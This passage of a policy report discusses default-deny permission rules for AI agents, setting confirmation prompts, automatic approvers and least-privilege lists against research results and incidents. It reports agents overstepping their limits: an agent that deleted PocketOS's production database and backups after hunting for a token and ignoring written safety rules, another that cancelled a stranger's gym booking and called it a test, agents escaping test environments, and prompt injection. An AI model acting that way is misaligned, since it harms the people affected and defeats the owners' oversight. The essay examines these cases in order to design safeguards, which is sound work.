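The weakness of the standard is that a person or some software must recognise an action as high-risk. When Bird's agent removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list, it described the action as a test. If the software had classified the removal as a harmless test, the standard would not have required confirmation. A default-deny list that allowed only ordinary bookings would have stopped the removal however the agent described it. The best arrangement is probably a list that limits what the agent can do, with Yao's confirmation rule for serious actions within those limits.

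Yao points out that existing coding agents mostly ask permission for technically risky actions, such as running a command or editing a file. They may not ask before an action that is technically trivial but legally important, such as accepting a contract by email. Permission that the user gave during setup is also little help if the agent has been running by itself for weeks.

### Does the law require default-deny?

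Some laws and bills require permission for particular actions, but not for everything an agent does. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would let users revoke an agent's authority. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon*, it would also bar an agent from passing its authority to another agent without permission, which is a default-deny rule for one type of action.

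California has adopted a narrow confirmation rule for employers. Hale (2026) reported on 1 October, in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, that Newsom had signed SB 947. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the law forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system's decision. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the result. The rule applies whether or not the employer has authorised the system to dismiss people.

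The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, but not a list of every action a system may take. The closest EU equivalent to default-deny is in data protection law, which forbids a company to process personal data unless it has one of six legal grounds. This rule already applies to agents that handle such data. However, one of the grounds is the company's own "legitimate interests", which is much vaguer than the permissions an engineer would list.

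Erik P has proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, publish a general standard based on the rule "no credential, no action". An agent could take a high-impact action only after software had verified its permission and identified who was accountable. This is one person's suggestion, and a NIST standard would normally be voluntary. A court could still treat such a standard as evidence of reasonable care, and an owner that let its agent do anything not forbidden would then have to explain why a list of permitted actions would have been too expensive or too restrictive.

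## What default-deny rules cost and prevent in practice

Stopping an agent for approval takes up its user's time, and the amount depends mostly on how many actions the rule covers. For example, an employee might give her agent 20 tasks a day, each requiring 40 actions. If the agent asks before every action, she gets 800 prompts a day, which take about 2.2 hours at ten seconds each. If it asks only before consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, and each task has about three of them, she gets 60 prompts, which take ten minutes.

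Neither figure includes the time the agent spends waiting while she is in a meeting. Both also assume that she reads the prompts.

### Prompts that people don't read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of the permission prompts from its coding agent. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't by themselves prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

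An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The employee with 800 prompts a day would reach her fiftieth during her second task, or during her seventeenth if each task had three prompts.

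Anthropic sells the automatic system that did better in this experiment, and people may be more careful with their own files than testers are with someone else's. Even so, a catch rate of 5 per cent is very low.

Agents could instead ask users for approval less often, and about things they can judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Some of those rejections surely had nothing to do with safety, since a programmer may dislike a plan for other reasons, but they show that people read plans. An agent could therefore describe a whole task in one prompt and ask again only if it needs to depart from the plan.

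People also turn prompts off when they get too many. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A strict rule may therefore protect users less than a milder one if its prompts lead them to switch it off.

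### Letting software approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, since programmers can normally review and undo such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second AI model. This model first makes a quick decision, erring towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it would block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could bias it towards approval, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

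The system blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that a tester had approved. It let through only 6 that a tester had caught.

The system did less well on a harder set of 52 actions from real sessions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic reports that the system missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The system also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would mean about three wrong blocks a day for the employee whose agent takes 800 actions. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way.

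In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the model might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Courts face much the same problem when they decide what a vague request authorised.

An independent test found far higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about which jobs or files the agent could touch. The automatic approvers let through 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. They also blocked 10 to 37 per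 cent of in-scope actions.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so poor judgment alone does not explain these approvers' mistakes. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files but did not say that it could delete only her own. A careful human reviewer who saw the same request might have approved the deletion too.

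Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify whose objects the agent could change and where, and had the approvers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, vague request | With the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
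| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for vague requests differ slightly from those in the original runs because the approvers' decisions vary between runs. The samples are also small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. But one extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stronger model mostly didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to miss far fewer out-of-scope actions than the usual model, but only because it refused to judge many of them, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

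Sometimes the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", a standard command for deleting temporary build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in some projects it might delete the source code instead. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A second model then decides whether to keep the result or undo it.

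On 682 tasks that carried a risk of harm, an agent with no approval system caused harm in 19.7 per cent and safely completed 57.4 per cent. Auto mode reduced harm to 14.8 per cent and safe completion to 44.0 per cent, while Caper reduced harm to 6.7 per cent and safe completion to 48.6 per cent. Part of the gap between the two systems comes from the surrounding software. When Wu and colleagues put Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's own approver, harm fell to 10.0 per cent. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it cuts off network access while it tests a command, which makes it much better suited to programming than to tasks such as booking hotels.

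### Whether agents notice what is missing

If agents recognised the gaps in their instructions and asked about them, nobody would need a list of permitted actions. Current agents do this only occasionally.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, each in one complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. The tests covered five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), with 20,160 runs in total. When the instructions were complete, agents kept to the restrictions in 98.7 per cent of runs. When the researchers left the restrictions out, agents kept to them in 4.7 per cent of runs, although they finished the work just as often.

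That second figure shows that when an agent may do anything nobody has forbidden, it will probably cross a limit the user forgets to mention. It doesn't show disobedience, since nobody had told the agents about the restrictions. The researchers had also put tempting but forbidden tools within reach.

On average across all the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in about 9 to 11 per cent of runs in three harnesses and 26.6 per cent in the fourth. They seldom asked when the missing information was a restriction. Huang and colleagues estimate that if users had fully answered every question the agents asked, success on those tasks would have risen only from zero to 3.2 per cent.

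Agents don't seem to be more cautious when the stakes are higher, either. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 types of task involved in running software systems and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in whether they named the exact target or said something like "the old one", and in whether they placed the task in a contained test system or a live, shared one. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of the low-stakes runs and 64.0 per cent of the high-stakes ones.

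When the agents did act, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. Vague targets caused the most errors. When the target was named precisely, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6 per cent when it was vaguest. These were smaller and older models, and the best current ones would probably do better. Even so, the indifference to the stakes is worrying because many confirmation rules rely on the agent to recognise a serious action.

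How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8 per cent of runs with OpenAI's own software but only 10.5 per cent with another company's. A victim who complains that an agent should have asked may therefore have a claim against the agent builder as well as the model developer. Instructing an agent to ask is unlikely to be enough. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), where agents could question a simulated user about incomplete programming tasks, good questions produced most of the improvement, but changing the agents' prompts helped only a little.

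Limits seem more reliable when the owner states them once, in settings that apply to every task. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action. For Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent. But the researchers had taken those limits from the answer key, and a real owner will forget some.

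### What a list costs in unfinished work

A task may go unfinished if the owner forgets to grant a permission it needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often needed permissions are missing when software chooses them. A small model read a description of each task, like one an office worker might give, and predicted which of 15 permissions the task needed. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11, but it granted unnecessary permissions more often. At these rates, the employee with 20 tasks a day would face about two to four interruptions or failures daily.

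In return, the small model's lists, combined with limits based on the worker's department, removed 84.4 per cent of the agent's access, weighted by risk, compared with 27.9 per cent for the department limits alone. The higher figure slightly overstates the benefit because it includes permissions that the model shouldn't have removed. Noyan had decided in advance that a company should rely on such a system only if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lacked a permission they needed, and neither model met that standard.

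Strict limits that ignore the task can make agents less successful and more expensive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions like those in a security-conscious company, with limited internet access, mostly read-only files and no administrator powers. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16 and 167 per cent. Seven tasks became impossible. Most of the extra failures came from agents running out of time or producing a wrong solution, rather than stopping early. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so clearly refusing a blocked action and giving the reason might save some of the wasted effort.

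Lists do much better against attackers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues had a model write a list of rules for each task and blocked every action that matched none of them. On a standard set of tests, successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agents completed about as much legitimate work as before. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) reports a fall from 48 to 7 per cent when the operating system gave an agent only the functions each task needed. The researchers took those functions from the tests' own solutions, so the result is roughly what a very careful owner could achieve.

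A list of permitted actions can change during a task, which addresses the standard objection that nobody can foresee every action the task will require. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent may discover new subgoals as it works, and the permissions it needs can change with them. In Progent, the model can propose changes to the list. A mathematical check determines whether a change widens the list, which needs approval, or only narrows it, which doesn't. Only 6 per cent of the proposed changes needed approval. No attacks succeeded when people reviewed the lists and every widening, though a tired employee might be less careful.

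*Trident* (2026) describes another way to handle unforeseen details. Suppose an employee asks her agent to pay an invoice, and only the email with the invoice names the supplier. Her employer can approve a template in advance that allows one payment, up to a cap, to any supplier already in its records. The software fills in the supplier after the agent reads the email. If the employee specified "at most $2,500", the software can lower the cap to that amount, but nothing in the email can raise it. Templates won't cover a task that is new to everyone, so the agent has to stop and ask.

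A harder objection is that several permitted actions can together cause harm, as in the shoe shop's leak. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a permitted action can also become wrong if the facts behind it change, as when an agent checks a price on Monday and pays it on Friday.

Owners can write rules about combinations, for example that an agent that has opened customer records may email only the customer concerned, but they will miss some combinations too. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports tests in which four of the failures, or 22 per cent, involved a combination that the rules didn't cover. Banning broad combinations also blocks legitimate work. When Noyan tried this without the task-specific lists, the bans blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Limits on totals block less legitimate work and are easier to write. A cap of $600 a day would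 stop an agent from making ten payments of $600 in a day, whatever the reason for each.

### Would the rule have saved PocketOS's database?

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is PocketOS founder Jer Crane's account of the April 2026 deletion. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data with a single call to Railway, which hosted it. Crane writes that some of the car rental firms that use PocketOS "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". He blames failures at the vendors and has an obvious interest in doing so, but the main facts are fairly clear.

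The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that when a credential failed in the test environment, the agent didn't ask for help and looked for a token that would let it delete a storage volume. The token it found was created for managing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting data. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data from its off-site disaster backups.

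Of the three forms of default-deny, refusing open-ended requests would probably have helped least. The job was routine, and even a more precise request would not have covered what to do when a credential failed. A confirmation rule would have helped if the prompt had read "Permanently delete the live customer database and its backups?" It would have helped much less if the prompt had shown only a technical command and a long identification number to a programmer who had already approved fifty other prompts.

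A strict list could have prevented the deletion, but only at some levels.

| Where the limit applies | The limit | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Don't run destructive commands without permission | No. The agent broke written safety rules |
| Tool | The agent may run shell commands | No. A shell command can make the call to Railway |
| Network | The agent may contact only listed services | Only if Railway was not on the list |
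| Credential | The agent can read only the token for the test environment | Yes |
| Token | This token can change web domains and nothing else | Yes |
| Hosting company | Deleting a live database requires a person's confirmation | Yes, if the person reads the request |

Railway was in the best position to limit the token. The limit would have worked with any agent and any instructions without adding any prompts, and Railway could have built it once for all its customers. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, but it would have had to know that a token for managing domains could also delete its data. Confirmation by the hosting company only works if the request goes to a person by a route the agent doesn't control. Otherwise, the agent could confirm the deletion itself.

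Automatic approval might also have worked. Anthropic lists incidents that auto mode should block, including a very similar one in which an agent hit a login error and began searching for other tokens. But auto mode lets an agent read files without a check, so the agent in this case could still have come across the token. The second model would then have had to recognise that nobody had asked for the deletion.

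The deletion strongly supports the objection that an agent may ignore a rule that exists only as an instruction. Training can make agents more obedient. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more access than a task needed, and its rate of safe success rose from 64.4 to 98.5 per cent. But they conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks and isolation. These safeguards can fail too, as OpenAI found when its agents got out of their test environment, but an owner can test a technical limit before relying on it.

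### Why a developer might avoid strict rules

A developer that adopts strict rules may lose customers to one that doesn't. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks altogether. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, but this may be because the most productive programmers adopted it first.

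Some strict rules don't make a developer's product less popular. No programmer would stop using Railway because a token for web domains couldn't delete databases. Stating the scope in advance also made agents more useful in tests by Yang and colleagues. Competition mainly discourages developers from prompting users frequently, which doesn't work very well anyway.

A developer has little reason to be the first to add a limit that slows people down, such as a pause before a large payment, if customers see the delay and strangers bear the losses it would prevent. A law that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage. Liability could have a similar effect if developers and owners had to pay for the accidents that a pause would have prevented. Employers also have good reason to impose stricter settings on their staff if they would otherwise have to pay.

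### Denying only costly or irreversible acts

A tiered rule requires an agent to ask permission only for serious actions. The employee's 60 prompts a day come from such a rule. The threshold for asking should depend on how burdensome asking is and how often it prevents harm.

If the employee's time is worth $60 an hour, a ten-second prompt costs about 17 cents. Suppose one in a thousand actions of some type is a mistake. If she catches every mistake, a prompt is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $170. If she catches 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold rises to about $1,200. At 5 per cent, it is about $3,300. Asking her about trivial actions therefore makes the prompts about serious ones less valuable, because it tires her and she catches fewer mistakes.

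Noyan's results allow a rough comparison of uniform and tiered rules. When the small model had to be at least 80 per cent confident before granting any permission, 27 per cent of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Under a tiered rule, it had to be 80 per cent confident for the riskiest permissions but only 60 or 40 per cent for the others. The share of tasks lacking a needed permission fell to 21 per cent, but the risk from unnecessary permissions rose by about a quarter. A design studio would probably accept that trade-off, but a hospital might not.

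Somebody still has to sort actions into tiers, and it is safer to sort them by what they can reach than by name, because names such as "make clean" can mislead. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded their scope in 14 to 38 per cent of runs when the task changed one contained thing, such as a file or a code branch. The figures were 60 and 77 per cent for two kinds of task involving shared live systems, such as those that direct web traffic. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

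An approver may also treat low risk as permission. In one test by Yang and colleagues, Codex's approver rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. It usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible, but these are poor reasons to approve an action that affects someone else. The place on the gym's waiting list that Bird's agent cancelled was worth very little money, so a rule based only on cost would have allowed the cancellation. A tiered rule should therefore cover effects on outsiders, as Yao's standard does, even when little money is involved.

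An action can also seem reversible when it isn't. Wu and colleagues tested a system that let an agent act, showed it what had changed and left it to undo any damage. Harm occurred in 21.2 per cent of tasks, slightly more than with no approval, partly because nobody can take back a password once it has been sent. An agent should therefore need permission before it sends confidential information to an outsider, even if the message looks routine.

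The developer can set sensible defaults for actions like these, since they are serious for nearly everyone. The owner should set the spending limits, because a $1,000 mistake that a bank would hardly notice could cost a small shoe shop a week's profit.
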